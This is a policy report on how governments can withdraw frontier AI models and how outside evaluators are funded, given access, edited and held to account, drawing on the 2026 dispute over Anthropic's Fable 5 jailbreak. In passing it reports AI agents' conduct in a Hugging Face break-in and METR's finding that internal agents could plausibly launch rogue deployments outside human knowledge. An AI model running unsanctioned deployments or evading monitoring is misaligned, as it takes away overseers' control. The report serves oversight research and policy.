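Urgency does not necessarily lower this threshold. The controls lasted 18 days, and a suspension of that length does far less damage than one lasting a year, but it also prevents less harm. If the damage it does and the harm it prevents both build up evenly over time, a shorter suspension reduces them in the same proportion and the threshold stays the same. Acting on weak evidence is easier to justify when much of the harm would come in the first few days, for example because attackers already have the technique. Good evidence for Semafor's report about China would therefore make the order much easier to defend. On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument.

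### Whether CAISI took part

Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. At a House hearing in July, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said that assessment was the job of CAISI, another part of the department, according to S&P Global (2026).

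His answer does not make clear whether CAISI examined Amazon's finding before the letter went out. CAISI seems to have tested one of the models days earlier, according to Transformer, but a general pre-launch test does not provide the same evidence as a review of a particular jailbreak.

CAISI's role after the order is clearer. Anthropic wrote that the centre's researchers had tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI has not given its own account, and officials had told it to stop publishing assessments. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's evaluators thought highly of safeguards that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had treated as inadequate.

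In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House had asked Lutnick on 18 June to explain the technical evaluations behind the order and name those who had helped prepare them. They also asked whether the department had tested every model against the same standard, and what would persuade it to restore access. Commerce could have answered much of this without revealing how the jailbreak worked.

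### How Anthropic got its models back

Mythos 5 became available again first, although it had fewer safeguards. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place to permit certain trusted partners" to use it (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The permission covered named organisations and the foreign employees of both those organisations and Anthropic. The government evidently considered a model with weak safeguards acceptable for users it had approved.

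The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Anthropic needed approval for those two weeks, although no American statute requires a developer to get approval for an AI model.

To satisfy the department, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases and passes blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. If Anthropic was right that the original weakness was minor, users gave up some usefulness for very little extra safety.

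Anthropic also promised government evaluators better access to future models than they had before the dispute. When a model significantly advances abilities relevant to national security, evaluators will get expanded early access to it and its safeguards, with help from company staff. Anthropic will quickly tell officials about serious jailbreaks and provide computing power for government tests. It presented these promises as part of a collaboration, but Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*.

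With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The current proposal scores four things:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find or obtain it

If Anthropic's account is right, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first. A scale like this would give officials a clearer basis for deciding when to act and help developers predict those decisions. But the companies that wrote this one sell or distribute the models in question and would prefer a scale on which few jailbreaks justify a recall, so government evaluators should have a say in where the levels fall.

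Two weeks after the Fable letter, the White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed to delay the wider release, but said it did not want such a process to become "the long-term default".

### Does using a model count as an export?

Bloomberg published the Commerce Department's letter on 16 June. It was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a licence for certain exports. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. Kessler told the House that they also don't need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Commerce has regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls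 Directive”* calls this letter's breadth unprecedented because it applied to every foreign national in the world.

The department cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in particular countries, such as China and Russia, which was an odd basis for cutting off Canadians and Germans as well. It did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. It also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

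The larger difficulty is that users never receive the model. They send prompts and get answers, while the weights stay on the developer's computers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that BIS said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not amount to releasing it, and that the bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

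Commerce has two possible replies. First, access can give away some of what the weights contain, because a foreign company can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But distillation is slow and incomplete, and the rules already exempt finished software even though an expert could laboriously reconstruct its source code. Second, Rozenshtein suggests that individual answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to make regulated items such as hacking tools. But the letter restricted the models as a whole and did not mention particular answers.

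The legal case for controlling access therefore looks weak. A control on the weights alone would have had a firmer legal basis, but it would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, possibly including people it needed to fix the problem. One company sued over the order on 23 June, a week before Commerce lifted the controls, but Anthropic negotiated instead. A developer may find even a legally weak order too expensive to fight while its best product is offline.

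### The June executive order and the August framework

President Trump had already signed an executive order, on 2 June, telling agencies to set up a voluntary framework for testing frontier models. Under the framework, developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who will also get early access. The order also established a clearinghouse where agencies share information about software vulnerabilities.

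*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its deadline at the start of August. The tests measure whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. As described, they would not cover a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology, though CAISI has agreements that let it test for such dangers separately.

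Several parts of the government share the work. While officials were developing the approach, Anthropic dealt with the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury, the Commerce Department (including CAISI) and the national security agencies. CBS News reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell which office makes the final decision, what result would count as dangerous, or what is supposed to happen after a dangerous result.

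Developers may decline to take part in the framework, and nothing made public about it gives the government a right to refuse a release. But Kessler warned at the July hearing that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model whose developer bypasses the order's procedure, S&P Global reported. After what happened to Anthropic, developers have good reason to take that warning seriously. A company that skips the tests risks an export letter, and presumably so does one that does badly on them. In practice the framework is less voluntary than its description, and its unpublished criteria leave officials a lot of discretion.

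Officials had complained to Axios that Anthropic launched Fable 5 without waiting for the order's clearinghouse, which, according to The Decoder, could have approved the release. The complaint is only partly fair because, although Anthropic could have waited, the order was a week old and the testing framework was two months from completion. Anthropic also says the clearinghouse is for handling software vulnerabilities, which is a different job from approving models.

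### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act sets out how the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, can get a model withdrawn. The strongest powers apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission could not have used these powers against Fable 5 in June, because they took effect only on 2 August 2026.

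Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU. The panel must set out the facts and its reasons. The Commission then decides whether to investigate, which it can also do without an alert. Companies that build products on a model can also complain if they think its developer has broken the Act.

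The Commission can next demand documents, including the developer's own test results. Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model if these documents are not enough to show whether the developer has met its obligations, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission can appoint independent experts to test the model, and can demand access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The Commission can fine a developer that refuses such access, whereas METR and UK AISI have to ask for it.

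Under Article 93, the Commission can then require a developer to meet its obligations, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can demand measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text attaches that condition only to risk reduction, while a withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article could allow the Commission to recall a model on less evidence than it needs to demand a better filter. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, since a recall does far more damage to the developer.

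The Act calls these measures "requests", but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one. It can also fine a developer for refusing access for an evaluation or supplying misleading information. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

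Developers normally get at least ten working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, although in urgent cases it can act first and hear them afterwards. They can also offer to reduce the risk, and the Commission can make those promises binding and close the case. Anthropic's settlement with Commerce was similar, but in the EU the promises would form part of a formal decision.

The Act does not require approval before launch. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The Commission's powers therefore probably would not have covered the kind of internal testing that led to the Hugging Face break-in.

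The Commission does not appear to have announced any withdrawal or recall since August. It can request documents and hold talks with a developer in private, so it may have used its milder powers without the public knowing.

### New York's RAISE Act

The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. Developers would have assessed the risk first, but the state's attorney general could have challenged their judgment in court.

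The governor and legislators then agreed on amendments that removed the ban and brought the Act closer to California's law. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

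The amended Act therefore gives no official an express power to bar a release, but it could still restrain a developer indirectly. If a company promises in its framework not to release a certain kind of model without safeguards, breaking that promise would violate the law. However, the company decides what to promise, and a $1 million penalty is small compared with the revenue from a frontier model.

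### How the powers compare

| Power | What triggers it | Evidence required | Timing | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export-control letter | Commerce decides that an export needs a licence | Under the rule cited for Fable, an unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use; no published technical test | Immediate, and in principle possible before release | Yes, if access counts as an export |
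| US voluntary framework | A developer offers its model for testing | Results of cyber tests; the criteria are not public | Up to 30 days before release | No known power to refuse |
| EU AI Act | An alert from the scientific panel, or the Commission's own concerns | "Serious and substantiated concern" after an evaluation for risk reduction; "necessary and appropriate" for withdrawal | Once the model is on the EU market, usually after a hearing | Yes |
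| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A breach of a duty to publish, report or follow a framework | Proof of the breach | From January 2027 | No |

The American letter is by far the fastest of these powers, which is useful when attackers are already exploiting a weakness. But it was fast because officials skipped steps that might have caught a mistake. If they had taken a few days to run Amazon's technique on GPT-5.5, they would have learned whether Fable increased the danger. The European procedure makes such a comparison more likely, because the Commission has to justify its measures and the developer can usually respond first. The procedure could be too slow in an emergency if officials hesitated to use the exception for urgent cases.

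None of these laws lets an evaluator's finding stop a model by itself. The EU's scientific panel comes closest, since it has a legal right to issue alerts. In Washington, access to senior officials mattered most in June. UK AISI and the US government's testers had examined Fable's safeguards before launch, but the finding that led to the order came from a company whose chief executive could speak to the Treasury Secretary the same day.

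The powers also differ in geographical reach. Because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality, customers in Europe and Asia also lost access to Fable 5 after the US government's letter, although their own governments had no part in the decision. A withdrawal under the AI Act would apply only to the EU market, and the developer could keep selling the model elsewhere.

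## Payment, access and the right to publish

An outside evaluator's independence depends on who pays for the work, who controls access to the model and the staff, and who controls what the public gets to read.

An evaluator can be independent in one of these ways but not in another. METR takes no money from developers, but when it studied OpenAI's internal systems in the summer of 2026, the terms did not let it decide for itself whether to reveal what the company had removed from the published summary. Conversely, a firm that charges a developer its full fee could have a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds.

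The table compares the main arrangements of 2026. The terms of Anthropic's three tiers come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who controls access | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Frontier Risk Report on four developers | METR's donors; developers also give METR free use of models | Each developer, which could also drop out | METR, but developers could redact non-public facts about themselves |
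| OpenAI's summer pilot with METR and Redwood Research | METR takes no payment from developers | OpenAI, which escorted the researchers | Evaluators published a broad summary, which OpenAI could redact |
| Anthropic's first tier, including SecureBio | The tiers don't settle this | Anthropic, for a narrow investigation | Anthropic must approve |
| Anthropic's second tier | The tiers don't settle this | Anthropic, which gives more information | The evaluator, subject to redactions it can dispute in public |
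| Anthropic's third tier: six METR staff | METR's donors | Anthropic, which gives access close to an employee's | The evaluator, on similar terms to the second tier |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which promises access close to an employee's | Unsettled when Anthropic announced the deal |

### Donations, fees and free model use

METR is funded mainly by donations. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million raised over six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions for all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026). It also receives money from UK AISI and has a small contract with the European AI Office. Developers give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models for evaluations and research. A developer can withdraw these tokens, though METR's new funding makes that less of a threat than it would have been in 2024.

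METR has also tightened its rules on donors. Barnes, its founder, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". It was then open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, with limits such as excluding senior decision-makers. It now refuses donations from any employee of a frontier company. Critics including David Sacks still question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses the concern about money, but friendships with a company's staff can also make evaluators lenient.

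Apollo Research thinks developers should pay for evaluations. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market fee, refuses any fee that depends on the outcome, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. Apollo wants evaluation to become an established industry, and donors alone might not support one large enough to test every important model.

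Even when an evaluator's fee doesn't depend on its findings, the hope of repeat work can discourage it from publishing a critical report. Suppose a firm earns $1 million for each evaluation and hopes to do five more for the same developer. If a critical report would cut its chance of getting each job from 90 to 50 per cent, publishing it would cost the firm an expected $2 million (0.4 × 5 × $1 million). Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues warn in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that evaluators who rely on continuing demand from developers have an incentive to produce favourable assessments. Apollo needs developers to hire it again, and METR faces a version of the same problem because it needs them to renew its access.

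### Accenture and the open letter

On 18 September 2026, Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside Anthropic, led by Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years.

Accenture and Anthropic were already business partners. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) had announced the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a consulting practice built around Claude, and a plan to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on the model. Accenture therefore benefits when businesses adopt Claude, and a report that Claude was unsafe could damage Accenture's sales.

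On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". Its minimum conditions were that frontier AI companies not own or govern an evaluator or have other significant business with it, and that the evaluator not accept any reward that depends on its findings. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* attributes the letter to a group of evaluators and points out that Accenture's partnership with Anthropic conflicts with the condition against other significant business.

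The letter's minimum conditions allow a developer to pay an evaluator a fixed fee, so Apollo's policy is compatible with them. The conditions do not address the evaluator's hope of being hired again. Accenture may be less swayed by that hope than a small evaluator, because it has many other clients and could survive losing Anthropic. It also plans to work with other developers in a similar role, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership*. Even with other evaluation clients, though, it would still have a stake in Claude's sales.

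Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. It said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

### Working inside the developer

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with nearly the same access as an employee. They can observe a model's training, follow the decisions about its release and question the people who make them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to admit embedded evaluators in September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

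METR's arrangement with Anthropic, announced on 15 October, comes closest to what they described. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and access to roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. The researchers do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of the model's architecture.

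Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to that of the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but METR is at Anthropic by agreement, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

OpenAI gave narrower access in its summer pilot, which ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted both researchers on its premises and had them use its own devices, which stayed in the building. Reuters reported that OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the evaluators agreed to publish only a broad summary.

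On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is to have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information from it on grounds of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Transluce has access only to the models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. OpenAI acknowledged that METR's study would be narrower than METR had proposed.

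Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, concluded that this fell short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. So did thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, despite praising the choice of evaluators. OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase, so later terms may be broader.

If a company chooses which employees an evaluator interviews, it can leave out those who think the safeguards are inadequate, and those are the people the evaluator most needs to meet. In October METR had proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

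### Who has the last word on a report

Amodei had said that embedded evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that, as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic disputed that this was true of all its discussions.

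By 8 October Anthropic had reportedly become more flexible with some evaluators. It announced its terms with METR a week later. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly without revealing what the company removed. METR had less freedom in September, when it published a summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic could review and edit that text, though METR approved the final version.

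Newer partners are in a weaker position because Anthropic keeps the right to approve their reports while they learn how its models work and the two sides get to know each other. One of them, SecureBio, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish. A cautious start is reasonable for an untested evaluator, but SecureBio must now criticise Anthropic's work in a report that Anthropic has to approve, knowing that the report may affect that decision.

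OpenAI told Reuters that it does not seek approval rights over the full text of evaluators' reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. METR and Redwood could not make that disclosure in the summer pilot, though they expected more transparency in future.

Redaction is only one way to influence a report. According to RBC-Ukraine, relaying Reuters, OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face break-in, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, and removed non-public information. The researchers said their main conclusions were unaffected. One reader commented that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI had editorial control and could end the arrangement or stop providing free tokens. That goes too far if the researchers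 are right about their conclusions. Still, emphasis affects how alarmed readers will be, and they cannot judge the changes without seeing the earlier draft.

Apollo's November agreement with OpenAI is more detailed. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

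The rule on employees' statements protects OpenAI against rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company some control over the testimony most likely to embarrass it. Apollo's right to report a refusal is therefore valuable, because it at least lets readers know that something is missing.

### METR's silent exit option

METR's first Frontier Risk Report assessed the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four.

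The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR considered a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. But a company could make a "silent exit", leaving the project for any reason without METR telling anyone, until it approved the use of its non-public information.

Letting developers withdraw silently can distort the results even if every published sentence is true. Suppose ten developers join such a project and three have serious weaknesses. If two of those three withdraw, the report will cover eight developers and find serious weaknesses at one. Readers will think the problem affects 12.5 per cent of the group when the true figure is 30 per cent. The actual report names four participants, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth dropped out.

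METR explains in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its work depends on strong working relationships with companies, and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions along the way. This is why it offered the silent exit. It also had a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions, and mentioned them in the report only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. Companies had some interesting supporting details removed without any note to readers.

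METR also tried to avoid inviting obvious comparisons between the companies. That probably made it easier for rivals to take part together, but it left customers and officials without information they could have used to choose between developers.

In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful author would do the same, but METR's account does not show whether it would have been equally strict with a weak claim that flattered a company.

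METR stands by its conclusions, which were uncomfortable for the companies. It found that their internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but not to make them hard to shut down. The option to leave silently evidently did not prevent a critical report. METR also disclosed these compromises, so readers can allow for them, which they cannot do when an evaluator keeps its terms private. A better rule would be to announce the participants at the start, so that everyone could see if one left, though fewer companies would probably join.

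### OpenAI's dismissal of three employees

Embedded evaluators rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in.

Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR. He wrote that OpenAI told him, verbally and without details, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes him as writing, "To be clear, talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

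Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three fired researchers said in a letter to OpenAI's safety bodies that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang warned that the dismissals would discourage remaining staff from raising concerns or working closely with outsiders.

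On 9 October, OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that there had been a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* quotes the company as saying the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". The company said it generally keeps employment matters private, and it did not specify what information was involved.

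Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. A company has to be able to dismiss someone who leaks secrets, and it may have good reasons not to publish the details. But whether or not the accusation is true, other employees have good reason to say less if they know only that two colleagues say they lost their jobs over contact with evaluators. Balesni wrote in a post quoted by CNBC that former colleagues were afraid their phones would be searched for messages to outsiders.

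Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. OpenAI did not pull back completely, since METR was among the four organisations that signed agreements in November. OpenAI could reduce the remaining damage by telling staff in writing what they may share with evaluators and whom to ask when they are unsure. Employees could then cooperate without guessing what is allowed.

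### The developers' case for confidentiality

Developers have secrets to protect. A new training method can be extremely valuable to a rival, and an embedded evaluator may see several before anyone outside the company does, and may later work at a competitor. According to Reuters, developers worry that evaluators could take information to rivals without publishing anything.

Evaluators can also be easier to attack than the companies they study. METR's *Updates* describes two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible infrastructure. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) sets out six levels of confidentiality and limits who sees the most sensitive material. But a nonprofit with fewer than 50 full-time staff will find it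 hard to match the defences of a company with thousands.

Some information should stay private to protect other people. Customers have not agreed to let evaluators read their data, and describing a flaw in a monitoring system publicly could help someone exploit it before the developer fixes it.

These are good reasons to control how evaluators work. For example, requiring them to use company devices on company premises reduces the risk of a leak without changing what they can conclude. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest on-site work for this reason. The companies have also discussed having their own employees observe embedded teams, which would discourage both leaks and frank conversations. Another proposal would stop an evaluator's staff from working at two developers at once. That would be difficult for METR, whose six researchers at Anthropic already make up more than a tenth of its staff.

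The case for confidentiality is weaker when a developer uses it to control conclusions. A competitor learns little from the sentence "the monitoring did not catch most of the sabotage", though it might learn a lot from a description of how the monitoring works. Cases are harder when the secret information is itself the evidence of risk. The best available compromise is to agree on narrow categories of redaction before the evaluation starts, so that the developer has to decide what counts as secret without knowing which facts will embarrass it.

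### The Gujarat trial

The best experimental evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The state required plants with high pollution potential to have an outside auditor measure their emissions and report them to the environmental regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to test an alternative over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

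They took 473 plants and put a randomly chosen half of them, roughly, under new rules:

- The plants could no longer choose their auditors, who were assigned at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

The remaining plants kept the old system, which was largely corrupt. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of these plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

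These figures show how little a clean report was worth. Of every 100 plants, auditors passed 93. Even if all seven that failed really were over the limit, another 52 offenders were among those that passed. The probability that a plant with a clean report was breaking the limit was therefore at least:

52 ÷ 93 ≈ 56%

Someone who knew nothing about a plant would have put the probability at 59 per cent, so a clean report made almost no difference.

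Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. The plants' emissions also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). This reduction was modest and came mostly from the worst polluters.

### What carries over to AI

The trial shows that professional auditors may report quite differently when the company they audit no longer picks and pays them. This supports Anthropic's view that funding should eventually come from a pool or a government. It also suggests that hiring an outside auditor, as the companies in the White House Accord have voluntarily promised to do, may achieve little while the company still chooses the auditor.

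The trial does not show that independent funding is enough. The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so they could not isolate the effect of the change in payment. METR's funding from donations corresponds only to that change. Anthropic still chose METR, and no developer has accepted a randomly assigned evaluator.

Random assignment would also be harder in AI. One qualified engineer can measure a chimney about as well as another, but Apollo can't stand in for SecureBio on virology. A public body could choose at random among evaluators with the same specialism, but for some risks there may currently be only one or two.

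For some tests, an evaluator's fee could depend partly on how closely a second team's scores match its own. The second team could, for example, run the same cybersecurity tasks on the same version of a model. This would not work for METR's judgment about the causes of Anthropic's faster progress, because careful and honest teams could disagree about them.

AI evaluators' likely faults also differ from those of the auditors in Gujarat, many of whom reported false numbers. There is no comparable evidence against AI evaluators. METR reports milder effects in its own work, such as redactions it did not contest and comparisons it avoided. Repeating an evaluator's measurements would not reveal a comparison it chose to leave out.

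Auditors in Gujarat sent their readings to a regulator that could punish plants, which gave the worst polluters a reason to clean up once the readings became accurate. Chimney readings also contain few trade secrets, so plants had little excuse to withhold them. In OpenAI's summer pilot, the company being evaluated received the full report, while the public received a summary. Paying the evaluators differently would not have changed who could read the full report.

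## How evaluations can be challenged and evaluators held to account

Suppose an evaluator reports that a model completed a simulated cyberattack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a regulator orders the developer to withdraw the model. The developer could argue that the count is wrong because the model found the answer online in one of the three successes. It could accept the count but argue that beating a simulated network with no human defenders is weak evidence of danger to a real one. It could accept the count and the test's relevance but argue that a 30 per cent success rate is too low to justify a withdrawal. It could also object that the regulator gave it no chance to reply.

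These objections concern the measurement, its interpretation, the threshold and the procedure. They need different evidence and lead to different remedies.

| What is in dispute | Who can usually object | Where | Useful evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | The developer, or another evaluator with access to the model | With the evaluator | Test logs, a repeat of the test | A corrected figure or a new test |
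| Interpretation | Anyone who can read the full report | With the evaluator, in a published review, or before whoever makes the decision | Results for other models, control conditions, known limits of the test | A rewritten conclusion, with the figures unchanged |
| Threshold | In principle anyone affected, in practice mostly developers | With the company, regulator or legislature that set it | Estimates of harm and benefit | A new threshold, usually for later models |
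| Procedure | Whoever had a right to be heard, usually the developer | With the regulator, then in court | Letters, dates, the evaluator's contracts | A fresh decision, which may be the same as the old one |

Disputes tend to combine several kinds of challenge. After the US government forced Claude Fable 5 offline, Anthropic disputed the interpretation, the threshold and the procedure, but not the measurement, since it did not deny that Amazon's jailbreak worked.

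### Comments on a draft

An evaluation is easiest to correct before anyone has acted on it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend giving companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors while preventing undue influence on the conclusions. Preventing that influence is harder. OpenAI's changes to the tone and emphasis of the Hugging Face report show how easily a right to comment becomes a right to edit. If evaluators published the developer's comments beside their own replies, readers could at least see what the developer had asked for.

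*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal for settling disputes. An independent verification organisation is a licensed outside body that checks whether an AI system meets set requirements. Under the proposal, the company receives the full findings and can either fix a fault or dispute it. If it fixes the fault, the evaluator retests the system and checks that the change has not broken something else.

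A panel of qualified evaluators who took no part in the original work would hear technical disputes. A protected reserve would fund the panel, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block its use. The record would show any remaining disagreement. A separate arbitrator would make binding decisions about access. A company that refused to provide information would have to suggest an alternative. If the information never arrived, the evaluator could report that it had insufficient evidence, so a company could not pass the evaluation by withholding evidence.

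That last rule seems the most useful part of the proposal, and evaluators could adopt it now. The panel would be harder to set up, because some fields have so few specialists that its members might be the evaluator's friends, former colleagues or competitors.

### Repeating the test

A challenger who doubts a measurement can try to replicate it, but a failed replication proves less than it seems to. Suppose a second team repeats the cyberattack test and the model fails all ten attempts. If both teams' attempts were equally likely to succeed, the three successes among the 20 attempts would still all belong to one team fairly often:

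2 × C(10,3) ÷ C(20,3) = 2 × 120 ÷ 1,140 ≈ 21%

Here C(10,3) is the number of ways to choose three attempts out of ten. A result of 0 out of 10 is therefore compatible with the first team's 3 out of 10. The original logs are better evidence in a dispute about so few attempts, because they show whether the three successes were genuine.

The developer may not be allowed to see those logs. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe a "mutual privacy problem", in which each side needs something that the other has good reason to hide. Let P be what a party wants to keep private and R what it requires from the other party, with D for the developer and E for the evaluator. The problem exists when these two overlaps both contain something:

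P(D) ∩ R(E) and P(E) ∩ R(D)

The evaluator may need access to the model's internal states, which could help a thief reconstruct the model, and the developer may want to see the test questions, which it could use to train its next model to pass the test.

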